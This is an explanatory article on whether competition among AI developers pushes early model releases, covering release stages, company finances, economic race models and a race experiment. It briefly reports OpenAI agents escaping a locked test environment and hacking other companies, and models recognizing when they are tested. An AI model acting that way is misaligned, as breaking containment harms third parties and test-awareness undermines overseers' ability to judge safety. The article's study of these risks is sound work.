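# Competition between AI developers as a reason for releasing capable systems

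## How a developer decides to release a model, and where competition enters

Frontier developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. In the United States, the main ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceX. These companies have released new models every few months since OpenAI launched ChatGPT in 2022. Their leaders often cite competition as the reason, arguing that if one company held back a capable model, a rival would release a similar one. Some researchers who have left these companies, including Geoffrey Hinton, who resigned from Google in 2023, describe the same pressure as a danger.

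Suppose a company has finished a model, and a rival is about to launch one of similar ability. The staff who test for dangerous uses want another month, mostly to find out how much the model would help someone break into computer networks. If the company waits, some customers will try the rival's model and may not come back. If it releases now, it will learn from actual use what the tests might have shown, and people may be harmed in the process. Companies, their critics and economists disagree about whether competition in cases like this forces the early release, is merely an excuse for it, or produces better models and safeguards than waiting would.

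### From training to release

Release means making a model available to people outside the company, whether to selected customers, to the public, or as downloadable weights (the learned numbers that make up the model). It follows months of work, during which the company can wait at several points.

Development starts with pre-training, when the model learns general abilities from an enormous amount of data. This is the longest and most expensive stage, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026), an account of an essay that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published on 30 November 2026. In the essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the pre-training of its next flagship model from November to January at the earliest, to strengthen the model's safeguards first. A developer that waits at this stage does not yet know what its rivals will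 be selling when its model is ready, so it responds to competition by guessing what they will release, rather than by reacting to a particular launch.

Further training then turns the raw model into something people can use. In one common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, hired workers judge the model's answers, a second model learns their preferences, and the developer uses that second model to train the first.

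A company's own staff usually get a model before anyone else. This is called internal deployment, which means a company's use of its own model for its own work, whether or not it later releases the model. Anthropic told investors that Claude, its family of models, wrote more than 90% of the contributions to its codebase in September 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). A model can do harm even at this stage. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents, models that carry out tasks on computers by themselves, had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two other companies, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Amodei therefore wants the law to require a risk assessment before internal use as well as before sale. He also proposes that for the first 14 days after training, a developer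 be allowed to use the new model for safety and security work but not for research into making models more capable.

Before release, testers measure what the model can do in fields such as biology and hacking, and whether it misbehaves without being asked to. Most frontier developers have a safety framework, a published policy that ties capability levels to tests and safeguards. The safeguards include filters that block dangerous requests, account monitoring, and protection of the weights against theft.

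Another month of testing can still leave a developer uncertain whether a model is safe. Anthropic acknowledged in the draft prospectus for its share sale that a model may recognize when it is being tested, which it called a "significant limitation" on its ability to judge safety, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026) quotes the company's warning to investors that some capabilities "may not be discovered until after a model has been deployed". Supporters of iterative deployment, the policy of releasing successive systems and strengthening safeguards based on how people use them, can take this as a reason not to wait, while critics can take it as a reason to widen access slowly, because withdrawing a model cannot undo what users have already done with it.

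Staged release is a compromise in which the company opens the model to a few users and widens access as it gathers evidence about the risks. Anthropic let only approved users try the first Claude, then released Claude 2 to the general public in July 2023, according to Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn't destroy humanity*. The company can still stop between stages, but not once it has published the weights, because nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have copied. A company can also stop very late. OpenAI pulled the planned launch of GPT-6.1 Astra in autumn 2026 because the model failed its safety standards, according to Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap* (2026).

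Executives decide whether to release a model, within the rules of their safety framework and under whatever control the board exercises. At Anthropic, the seven founders keep 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust can appoint a majority of the directors, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues, existential risks from AI* (2026). The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the share structure as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. Outside shareholders can sell their shares but cannot outvote the founders. The federal government has also begun to take part. Axios describes the Trump administration as an industry gatekeeper since April 2026, when Anthropic revealed how well its unreleased model Claude Mythos could find and exploit security flaws. Amodei wants Congress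 to go further and let a regulator ban the release of a model that proves too dangerous.

### What people mean by competition

Competition for customers most directly affects when a developer launches a model. About 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from customers who pay according to how much they use. Muppidi and Hirsch report in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic's business* that five customers supplied roughly a quarter of revenue in the first nine months, and that many could cut their spending at any time. Anthropic told investors that it needs a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases to remain competitive. Reuters reporters wrote in The Korea Times' *Anthropic's IPO prospectus shows sweeping AI vision, surging costs* (2026) that Anthropic released Opus 5.5 in September to counter the momentum of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic declined to comment.

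Anthropic's prospectus reports that more than 80% of the latest quarter's revenue came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. This figure shows how quickly the products turn over. If customers move to each new Claude as it appears, most revenue will come from recent models whether or not a rival is close behind, so the figure can't be used to estimate how many customers Anthropic would lose by delaying a release by a month.

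Developers also compete for capital. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) reports that two people told Reuters that OpenAI was hurrying to secure investors' commitments before Anthropic's listing. One of them said OpenAI had told investors that its growth accelerated after the launch of Astra. A launch can therefore help a company raise money before it has earned much. Companies have some freedom to resist this pressure, though. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in September that safety worries made it "an ill-advised moment to go public". He may have given up little by saying so, since OpenAI had already indicated that it was unlikely to be ready before 2027, according to Hindustan Times' *Should Anthropic press pause on a potential $2trn IPO?*.

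Developers also compete for staff, though less visibly. Good researchers are scarce, and many want to work on the most capable models, so a company that falls behind may lose people as well as sales. Inside a company, safety research competes with model development for the same researchers, money and computing power, as Anthropic acknowledged in its draft prospectus. Competition for staff could reduce caution or increase it, since some researchers prefer a careful employer. That preference is part of the case for a "race to the top", the claim that a leading company's good practices spread because rivals must match them to win staff and customers.

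The wish to lead in AI that helps to build AI also pushes developers to train models and deploy them internally. thezvi reads the prospectus as making this goal the core of Anthropic's business plan and warning that the company will lose to its rivals if it fails at this. The goal gives a developer no obvious reason to sell a model, and a developer with no other goal might keep its best model to itself.

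Companies also cite rivalry between states. Axios reports that American developers and officials fear China will take the lead if the US slows down alone. Some of this rivalry is commercial. For example, the Chinese firm Moonshot sells access to its Kimi K3.1 Pro at half the price of Claude Opus 5.5. The national security argument is a stronger reason to build a capable model than to release one, because a government can use a model that hasn't been released to the public.

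### The money at stake

The published financial figures for OpenAI and Anthropic, the two closest rivals, vary in reliability. Zitron's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (2026) reports OpenAI's 2025 results from audited documents that he had seen and the Financial Times had verified. Jacobs's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* gives the breakdown. Anthropic's figures come from its prospectus, which under American securities rules must include audited annual accounts but may include unaudited ones for part of a year. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026) gives the annual results, and CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026) covers the first nine months of 2026. The most recent figure for OpenAI, reported in The Irish Times' *OpenAI tells investors revenue run rate is $20bn below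 earlier indication* (2026), comes from an unnamed source who spoke to Reuters.

| Company and period | Revenue | Operating loss | Standing of the figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | $13.07 billion | $20.92 billion | Audited, but never published by the company (Jacobs) |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.59 billion | $8.06 billion | Prospectus, full year, audit required (Daily Sabah) |
| Anthropic, January to September 2026 | $33.24 billion | $1.26 billion | Prospectus, part-year, no audit required (CNN Chile) |
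| OpenAI, September 2026 | Almost $50 billion, annualised | No figure | Unnamed source (The Irish Times) |

An annualised figure is often one month's revenue multiplied by twelve. OpenAI had earlier signalled almost $70 billion, and the source attributed the gap mainly to an attempt to produce a number comparable with Anthropic's. Anthropic counts sales made through cloud companies such as Amazon, while OpenAI leaves them out, so their raw totals aren't directly comparable. Net losses are also misleading, because $94.3 billion of Anthropic's $104 billion loss for the nine months reflects the rising value of convertible notes and similar instruments. Accounting rules treat that rise as a loss, although no cash leaves the company.

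Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 at $83 a share. The offering raised $81.3 billion, more than any previous stock-market debut, and private share sales brought the total above $107 billion, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). The shares closed that day at $97.17. At that price the company was worth about $1.3 trillion, or $1.8 trillion including shares promised to staff, The Paypers reports.

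These sums help estimate what the month's delay in the example would cost Anthropic. The company took in about $5.7 billion a month in the third quarter, and it would not lose that income by waiting, because its older models would keep selling. The delay would not threaten its survival either. At the end of September it held about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments, and had $69.8 billion in purchase and lease commitments due within a year. Its longer-term position is less comfortable, because its commitments, nearly all for computing, total $895.4 billion, and annual revenue must grow to hundreds of billions of dollars to cover such spending, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026). The accounts make it easy to understand why Anthropic might fear falling behind over several releases, but they do not support the idea that it could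 not afford to wait a month.

### Speed, precaution and justification

People who blame or invoke competition tend to conflate three claims. The first is that developers release models earlier than they would without a rival. The second is that competition makes developers less cautious, so they test less, accept weaker safeguards, or release models they would otherwise have withheld. If each company cuts precautions because the others do, they are in a race to the bottom. The third is the moral claim that the presence of a rival justifies release.

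A company can release a model earlier without taking less care if it hires more testers, runs tests in parallel, or drops other work. In December 2025, after Google's Gemini 3 had impressed users, Altman declared a "code red" at OpenAI and paused work on advertising, shopping tools and health agents so that staff could improve ChatGPT sooner, according to Asianet Newsable's *Why Anthropic’s IPO Might Just Be Juicier Than OpenAI’s* (2025). The only known effect of the rush was on those other products. Care can also decline while launch dates stay the same. Anthropic has said that safety work received 6% of the computing power for its AI research and development in a sample week of July 2026. If a rival's progress led the company to cut that share to 3%, nobody could tell from its release dates.

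A rival's presence justifies release only if other premises hold. The rival must be about to release something as dangerous, and the company's own release must add little to the harm. Usually the company also argues that staying ahead does some good, for instance by keeping a more careful developer in the lead. A company that stands to earn billions from a launch has an obvious interest in believing all of this. Even if their beliefs are honest, two companies may each predict the other's conduct correctly and together start a race that neither wants. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies took roughly this view in a 2026 petition for an international framework, arguing that "intense competitive pressure" prevents any one company from slowing down alone.

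No single kind of evidence can test all three claims. An economic model shows under what conditions rivals would cut precautions, but not whether those conditions hold in the AI industry. Experiments show how people behave in a simplified race, and surveys record what experts expect. Launch dates and test reports can show that one company launched a model soon after another, or that testing became shorter, but they rarely show what would have happened without the rival. Pauses show what a company loses by waiting.

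Company filings need more careful reading than their legal weight suggests. Anthropic told investors that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" that lack similar constraints. John Coffee, a securities-law expert at Columbia Law School, told the Hindustan Times that disclosing risks limits the company's liability for securities fraud if disaster strikes. Lawyers therefore have good reason to list every way caution might hurt the business, including harms that may never occur. Former employees can sometimes report things that filings leave out, such as a test that managers cut short, but people who resign in protest are not a random sample of the staff.

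## What economic models of races predict

When a company decides whether to test a model for another week, it weighs its own gains and losses, which can differ greatly from everyone else's. In an example with invented numbers, a company can release a finished model today or test it for one more week. The extra week would lower the chance of a harmful failure by 1 percentage point. A failure would cost the company $1 billion and other people $20 billion. There is also a 10% chance that a rival launches a similar model during the week, which would cost the company $500 million in sales.

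Waiting would reduce the company's expected losses by 1% of $1 billion, or $10 million, but cost it 10% of $500 million, or $50 million, in expected sales. The company therefore releases the model today, even though waiting would have saved society $210 million in expected harm.

The lost sales matter much less to society than to the company because the rival earns most of the money and the customers still get a model. The harm is a net loss, since nobody gains what the victims lose. Waiting also leaves customers without the new model for a week, but they would have to value that week at more than $210 million for an immediate release to be better overall.

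The same numbers help to assess the argument that a rival would release a similar model anyway. If the rival's model is just as dangerous, people who want to misuse a model can use that one, and the company's extra testing may achieve nothing. With a 10% chance of a rival launch, waiting a week still prevents $189 million of expected harm, and it prevents none only if the rival is certain to launch. But waiting is no longer in the company's own interest once the chance of a rival launch exceeds 2%.

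If both companies had to wait, neither would lose sales to the other. Each still has a reason to release first, and an agreement to wait might raise antitrust questions. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, yet both would do better if neither raced. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that the race to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, is not a prisoner's dilemma. It argues that racing isn't in anyone's interest, because it increases the racer's own risks and makes its opponents more likely to race. Whether that is right depends on how large the shared risk is and how rivals respond, and formal models can make both explicit.

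### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents an early model of an AI race, which assumes that precautions slow a team down. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, builds the first powerful AI. That AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

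A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. If a rival succeeds, the team values that outcome at 1 − e, where e is its "enmity", or how much it dislikes a rival's win. A team with e = 0 does not care who builds the AI, while one with e = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capability and the leader is ahead by Δ. To overtake a leader with safety s, the follower has to cut its safety to just below s − Δ. Its AI would then work with a probability of about s − Δ, so overtaking is worth about s − Δ to it. If it stays behind, it gets 1 − e when the leader's AI works, which happens with probability s, so staying behind is worth s(1 − e). The follower stays behind as long as s(1 − e) is at least s − Δ, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e. The leader wants to be as safe as possible without losing the race, so its safety is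 the smaller of 1 and Δ/e, which matches the result in the paper.

With e = 0.5 and a lead of 0.2, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60%. The follower gains nothing by overtaking, because it would have to lower its safety to 0.2, for an expected payoff of 0.2, and staying behind gives it the same payoff (0.4 × 0.5). With a lead of 0.5, the leader can choose complete safety, and there is no disaster. If the two are level, neither takes any precautions.

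The danger in this model therefore comes from close races between teams that badly want to beat each other. Today's frontier developers are close, but how large enmity (e) is for a company is less clear. A firm whose rival succeeds may lose sales and staff but still do good business, which is far better for it than a disaster. If e were only 0.1, a lead of 0.1 would be enough for complete safety. Armstrong and colleagues suggest lowering enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging projects.

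Adding teams makes a close race more likely. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and e is 0.5, the paper's formulas give an average disaster risk of 42% for two teams and 67% for five. Adding teams also raises the risk when teams know nothing about anyone's capability. It can lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability, because only weak teams take risks, and a weak team seldom wins when there are many teams.

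### What rivals know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information can make the race more dangerous. When no team knows any team's capability, including its own, a team that cuts safety a little raises its chance of winning only a little. A team that learns that a rival is just behind has a much stronger reason to cut safety. For two teams with the same values as before, the average risk is zero when neither team knows either capability, 42% when both teams know both, and 56% when each team knows only its own. The order of the last two depends on the assumptions. If e is 1 and capabilities range from 0 to 2, the risk is 42% with full information and 33% when each team knows only its own capability.

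These results assume that the team with the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) instead models states developing a dangerous military technology, where a higher score only improves the odds of winning. A "decisiveness" parameter sets how much the score matters. At zero, each state is equally likely to win, and at very high values the better performer almost always wins. More decisive races are usually more dangerous because a small cut in safety then greatly increases the chance of victory.

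Emery-Xu and colleagues model two opposite effects of learning a rival's capability. Racers who discover that they are far apart compete less, while those who discover that they are close cut safety drastically. The first effect is stronger unless the race is highly decisive, so the model usually finds less danger when both sides know each other's capabilities than when each knows only its own.

Competition for customers looks like a fairly indecisive race, at least over a single launch, because customers who switch to a rival's model can return when a better one comes out. A race to build AI that improves itself could be much more decisive, because a small lead might grow until nobody could catch up. Publishing test results may therefore make the first kind of race less intense and the second more intense.

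### When rivals can respond

Companies choose their level of caution repeatedly, as they release one model after another and watch what the others do. *To regulate or not* (Han et al., 2019; journal version 2020) models this as a race of many rounds. In each round, careful developers pay for precautions and move one step. Careless ones save that money and move faster, but they risk a setback, which in the basic version of the model hurts only themselves.

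A simple case of this set-up shows when private and common interests conflict. Suppose that careless developers move 1.5 times as fast but lose the prize to a setback with probability p, and that earnings along the way are negligible compared with the prize. Two careful developers share the prize. Two careless ones also share it but finish in two-thirds of the time, so each earns on average 1.5(1 − p) times as much per month as it would if both were careful. A careless developer facing a careful one takes the whole prize if it avoids a setback, so it earns on average 3(1 − p) times as much per month as it would if both were careful.

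If p is below one-third, both developers earn more when both are careless than when both are careful. Between one-third and two-thirds they face a prisoner's dilemma, since each gains by being careless but both would earn more if both were careful. Above two-thirds, a developer that expects its rival to be careful will be careful too, but one that expects a careless rival will be careless, because otherwise it gets nothing. These thresholds leave out harm to everyone else, and including it would make carelessness worse for society at every value of p.

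*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) analyses a similar conflict in which a disaster would hurt both companies. In the model, two companies can change their speed of development at any moment and respond to each other, while safety knowledge advances at a steady rate. A disaster becomes possible only when the more capable company goes beyond what safety knowledge can handle, and it would permanently end both companies' profits. A company's profit rises with its own capability and falls, by a smaller amount, with its rival's. Racing means developing at full speed, and pacing means advancing only as fast as safety knowledge does.

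Another example with invented numbers shows when cooperation holds. Developing at full speed raises a company's own profit by 40% a year, a rival at full speed lowers it by 20%, and safety knowledge advances at half of full speed. If both companies keep pace with safety knowledge, their profits grow by 10% a year. If both race at full speed, their profits grow by 20% a year, but both may lose everything in a disaster. They therefore prefer pacing together to racing only if racing brings a risk of disaster above 10% a year.

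A company that expects its rival to race regardless faces a harder choice. Slowing to half speed would cost it 20 points of annual profit growth, and it would do this alone only to avoid a risk above 20% a year. There are thus three outcomes:

- Below 10%, the companies race, and no promise to pace is believable.
- Between 10% and 20%, both racing and pacing can sustain themselves. If each company expects the other to pace, both do, and if each expects the other to race, both race.
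- Above 20%, pacing can still sustain itself, but racing by both companies at all times cannot, because either would gain by slowing down for a while.

In general, the two thresholds are (1 − g)(a − b) and (1 − g)a, where a is the growth in profit from a company's own progress at full speed, b is the loss from its rival's progress at full speed, and g is the speed of safety knowledge as a fraction of full speed. Fudenberg and Koh also allow the risk to grow as capability moves further ahead of safety. An average of the risks along the way then replaces the annual rate. Patience and faster safety research make pacing easier to sustain, while investors who want growth this year make it harder.

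In the middle range of risk, companies could slow down without a law if each trusted the other to do the same. But that range starts high. In the example, two companies that cared only about profit would accept almost a one-in-ten chance each year of destroying their own business. If they also counted some of the harm to the public, they would cooperate at lower risk.

Pacing also depends on how soon a company notices that its rival has sped up. Developers use models internally before release, so a rival can build a lead in secret. Fudenberg and Koh show that a longer delay between development and deployment makes cheating more attractive. With the invented numbers above and future profits discounted at 30% a year, pacing can survive a delay of about three years under their formula if the annual risk is 15%, but only about six months if it is 11%. Companies therefore have a reason to accept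 an embedded evaluator, an independent assessor who can see progress inside the company before the public does.

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, teams choose once, so they can use information about rivals only to decide how much safety to give up. When the race goes on, a company can also use this information to check that its rivals are keeping their side of the bargain, and rivals are deterred from cheating because they know it would start a race.

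### How much of the pressure comes from the prize

In the example of the extra week, two things push the company towards release. It ignores $200 million of harm because other people bear it, and it counts $50 million of lost sales that are mostly a rival's gain. The working paper *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) tries to measure these two forces separately. It models three developers during what it calls the takeoff period, from the first AI that automates machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, a catastrophe caused by any developer destroys the stake of all three, and arriving earlier improves a developer's odds of winning a commercial prize.

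Gan calculates how much an extra month of delay must reduce the risk of catastrophe before a developer accepts it. He measures this risk by cumulative hazard, the sum of the risks at each moment, which is close to the probability of catastrophe when that probability is small. With N developers, the required reduction is Nr + κ(N − 1)π, where r is the monthly discount rate, κ is how strongly arriving early improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value. Gan sets N at 3, r at 0.25%, κ at 0.075 and π at 0.5, which gives 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3%.

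If the three developers decided together, they would accept another month's delay if it reduced cumulative hazard by 0.25%. When they decide separately, the required reduction rises to 0.75%, because each counts only a third of the hazard it creates. The prize adds another 7.5 points, bringing the total to 8.25%. A developer deciding alone would refuse a month's delay that lowered cumulative hazard by 5%, even though all three would gain by accepting it together.

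| Scenario in Gan's model | Length of the takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Four or five developers race | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three developers race | 18 months | 75% |
| Two developers race | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three developers, no prize for speed | 55 months | 12% |
| Three developers under a common rule | 69 months | 6% |

Gan also calculates the effect of one of three developers slowing to the common-rule pace by itself. In the model, the other two then reduce the share of their computing power used for capability research from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. This is only about a quarter of the improvement that a common rule would bring, but it contradicts the claim that slowing down alone achieves nothing.

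These percentages depend on assumed inputs and are not forecasts. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He assumed that racing developers spend half of their computing power on capability research, then chose the value of κ that would make them do so. This assumption is the main reason the prize plays such a large role, since little else in the model could make developers accept so much danger. Averaged over the order in which he removes the two forces, the prize accounts for 65% of the extra risk from racing in the original version and 44% when he starts from a 25% chance of catastrophe. If the starting chance is below about 12%, no value of κ makes developers race at the assumed speed.

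Gan's model implies that if every developer published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and each would bear all of the danger that its research added. They would then, in theory, slow down to the pace a common rule would set. Actual developers publish late and keep some research private, and what they publish also reaches foreign rivals, which the model does not include.

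### When competition makes developers more careful

All of these models assume that a company gains speed by giving up safety. Research on innovation in other industries gives reasons to expect better results from competition. Philippe Aghion and colleagues found in *Competition and Innovation* (2005) that innovation among British firms first rises with competition and then falls, a pattern known as the inverted U.

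In some economic models, the effect of competition on innovation depends on how far apart the firms are. When firms are level, competition keeps their profits low, and an innovation lets one of them escape to a more profitable position, so more competition makes them innovate more. A firm that is far behind may stop trying if competition is intense, because it can expect only a small profit after catching up. When competition is weak, increasing it mostly stimulates level firms. When it is already intense, leaders tend to be further ahead, and increasing it mostly discourages the firms behind them.

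Several frontier developers are closely matched, so the inverted U supports their claim that rivalry produces better models sooner. A protected monopolist might offer an old model for longer and spend less on improving it. Customers would then wait longer for useful tools, such as those for finding security flaws or detecting fraud. Economic models that include only a prize and a disaster omit this drawback of limiting competition.

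The finding is weaker evidence about whether the better models would be safer, because Aghion and colleagues measured innovation by patents, which do not record the harm a product does to others. The theory's prediction that AI developers who fall behind would give up is also uncertain. In the laboratory race in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), players took more risks when they were behind. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which models rivalry between states, the result is less worrying for moderately hostile rivals, because the one behind uses a risky technology only if it catches up with the leader.

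*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), by Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield, directly addresses incentives for safety, though without a formal model. It describes how liability, reputation and informed customers can make safety profitable. In the example of the extra week, testing lowers the chance of failure by 1 percentage point and costs the company $50 million in expected sales. The company therefore waits if a failure would cost it at least $5 billion through liability, damage to its reputation and lost customers.

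Liability could bring the company's loss to that level. In the example, the company bears $1 billion of the $21 billion in total damage. If courts made it pay victims another $4 billion, waiting would break even, though the company would still bear only about a quarter of the total. Liability works best for failures that victims can trace to a particular model and that the company can afford to pay for. A hacked hospital may never learn which model the criminals used. No company could pay for a disaster that killed millions of people, so the threat of a lawsuit adds little once the damage exceeds what the company owns.

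Reputation has a similar effect if customers leave after a failure. Competition strengthens this effect, because customers can only leave if another company offers something comparable. A monopolist can delay a release without losing customers to a rival, but it also has less to lose if its model fails. Some developers rely on this reasoning when they speak of a race to the top. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) includes the effect in a version of the repeated race where careless developers sometimes get caught and then earn nothing from the market.

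A rough calculation shows how likely detection would have to be to cancel the gain from carelessness. Suppose two developers share each round's sales in proportion to their speed, a careless developer moves 1.5 times as fast as a careful one, and a developer caught being careless loses its sales for that round. Against a careful rival, being careless then raises a developer's share from 50% to 60%. If precautions cost nothing, a one-in-six chance of getting caught cancels the gain. If they cost a tenth of the round's total sales, the chance has to be one in three. A large prize at the end of the race would raise these figures, because a developer might then risk losing a round's sales to finish first.

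Informed customers can reward a developer for safety before anything goes wrong. In the example, the company would wait if buyers paid at least $40 million more for a model that had passed the extra week of tests. Businesses have good reason to pay for some kinds of safety. A bank wants a model that does not leak its records or obey instructions hidden in an email, and it can test competing products for both before signing a contract.

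The same bank gains almost nothing from a filter that stops a stranger from designing a pathogen, and the filter may annoy it by blocking harmless questions. Markets therefore reward developers more reliably for protecting customers than for protecting everyone else. For markets to reward safety, customers must also be able to tell a safe model from a dangerous one. Developers admit that their pre-release tests can miss dangerous capabilities, and buyers who rely on the developers' reports cannot know more than the developers do.

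People who hold the two views therefore disagree partly because they have different harms in mind. Competition may well produce assistants that make fewer serious mistakes for their users. Developers have weaker commercial reasons to prevent misuse that harms people other than their users, and their incentive to prevent a catastrophe that would bankrupt them depends mainly on how much they value their own survival.

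### The assumptions behind the predictions

The predictions depend heavily on how much a company gains by being first. In Gan's model, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 49% if arriving early matters half as much, and rises to 81% if it matters twice as much. Real companies may not know the value of a lead. Companies whose executives overestimate it will race harder than their own interests justify, and better information about customer loyalty could slow them down.

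The models of Gan and of Fudenberg and Koh also assume that safety knowledge grows while developers hold back. Without this growth, waiting in Gan's model only prolongs the time during which dangerous systems exist, and even developers acting together would not slow down. Supporters of iterative deployment could object that neither model allows anyone to learn from a release. If they are right, holding back a system also holds back some safety research, and the best policy may be a staged release.

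Both models also assume that a disaster ruins the companies themselves, which gives even a selfish company a reason to slow down. Many of the harms that testers look for are less dangerous to the developer. If criminals use an AI system to empty other people's bank accounts, its developer may face lawsuits and bad publicity but will probably stay in business. Companies have less reason to restrain themselves over such harms than the two models imply, so their restraint depends more on liability and reputation.

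Finally, most of these models describe how fast companies develop AI and don't treat release as a separate decision. A real company can keep an AI system from the public for months while using it to build the next one. That would protect people from misuse by customers, but it would not slow the race for capability. Fudenberg and Koh separate development from release by adding a delay before deployment, but they assume that a system earns money and creates danger only after the company deploys it. The escape of OpenAI's agents contradicts that assumption.

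## Experiments, expert surveys and measured races in science

The economic models assume that competitors understand their incentives and act on them. To see how people actually behave, researchers have run a simplified AI race with paid volunteers, surveyed experts, and studied a branch of biology in which scientists compete to publish first. Only the biology research compared strong and weak competition. The experiment and surveys show how people act, or what they expect, when a race is already under way.

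### A race for two players

Fernández Domingos and Han paired strangers online and asked each to play a company racing for "technological supremacy". In every round, both players chose at the same time between Safe development, which moved them one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. The race lasted at least five rounds. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so the average race lasted nine.

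Unsafe development also paid more in each round. Players earned 1 point each if both chose Safe and 2 each if both chose Unsafe. If their choices differed, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. The player who had moved furthest by the end won a much larger prize of 100 points, or split it if tied. Every 100 points were worth £2.

Unsafe development risked a "setback" that wiped out everything the player had earned in the race. Only players who won or tied could suffer one. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a cap of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the player's group. With a cap of 60%, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30% chance of losing everything.

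The paper's formulas give these average earnings for a player who makes the same choice in every round:

| Player's choice | Rival's choice | 10% cap | 60% cap | 90% cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | £1.18 | £1.18 | £1.18 |
| Unsafe | Safe | £2.19 | £0.97 | £0.24 |
| Safe | Unsafe | £0.11 | £0.11 | £0.11 |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | £1.22 | £0.54 | £0.14 |

With the 10% cap, choosing Unsafe gives a player a higher payoff whatever the rival does. With the higher caps, a player who has to stick to one choice does best by matching the rival.

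Players could also switch between Safe and Unsafe from round to round, which made it risky to rely on a rival's caution. In a nine-round race with a 90% cap, a player whose rival always chose Safe could win the whole prize by choosing Unsafe just once. This carried only a 10% risk of a setback and raised the player's average earnings from £1.18 to £1.99. Players therefore had some reason to choose Unsafe at every level of risk.

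### What predicted unsafe choices

The researchers recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website that supplies paid research participants, and 340 finished. Most of the others ran out of time or failed a test on the rules. Before collecting data, the researchers had publicly registered their main predictions. They expected players to choose Safe more often with the 90% cap than with the 60% cap. They also expected each player's appetite for risk, measured with a separate choice between gambles, to predict Unsafe choices.

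The data supported neither prediction. From the second round on, players chose Unsafe about 56% of the time with either cap, and their choice of gamble did not predict how they played.

The researchers added the group with the 10% cap later. Its members chose Unsafe 64% of the time, significantly more often than members of the other two groups. But the groups played at different times and differed in other ways. South Africans made up 69% of the analysed players in the 10% group and 23% in the 60% group. After the researchers adjusted for nationality, age, sex and appetite for risk, the differences between the groups were no longer significant.

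The researchers then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 players. Exploratory findings like these need more caution than confirmed predictions, because anyone who looks for enough patterns will find some by chance.

The clearest pattern was that players copied each other. A player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 to 1.9 times as high if the rival had chosen it in the previous round (regression coefficients of 0.61 to 0.64). A player who would otherwise choose Unsafe half the time would then choose it about 65% of the time.

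The size of this effect depends on the method. The coefficient fell to 0.28 in the type of analysis that the researchers had registered in advance, which allows some pairs to be more inclined to Unsafe play than others. It also narrowly missed the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.057).

The evidence is weaker for the claim in the paper's title, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. When both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, being a step further behind raised the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a third in a regression that controlled for the player's first move (p = 0.048). Without that control, the increase was about a quarter and was not statistically significant (p = 0.113).

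By contrast, the coefficients imply that players who had just chosen Unsafe were somewhat more likely to choose it again if they were ahead. In a simpler regression that estimates one effect of position for all situations, players who were ahead also chose Unsafe slightly more often, but the difference was not statistically significant. The paper's title therefore overstates the result. Falling behind may tempt players to choose Unsafe when both have just been careful, but the experiment does not show that it drives unsafe choices in general.

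The method could also hide a real effect of falling behind. Players who like Unsafe moves get ahead by making them and careful players fall behind, so comparing leaders with followers partly compares different kinds of people. Researchers could separate the effect of position from these differences by giving randomly chosen players a head start.

### What the experiment did not vary

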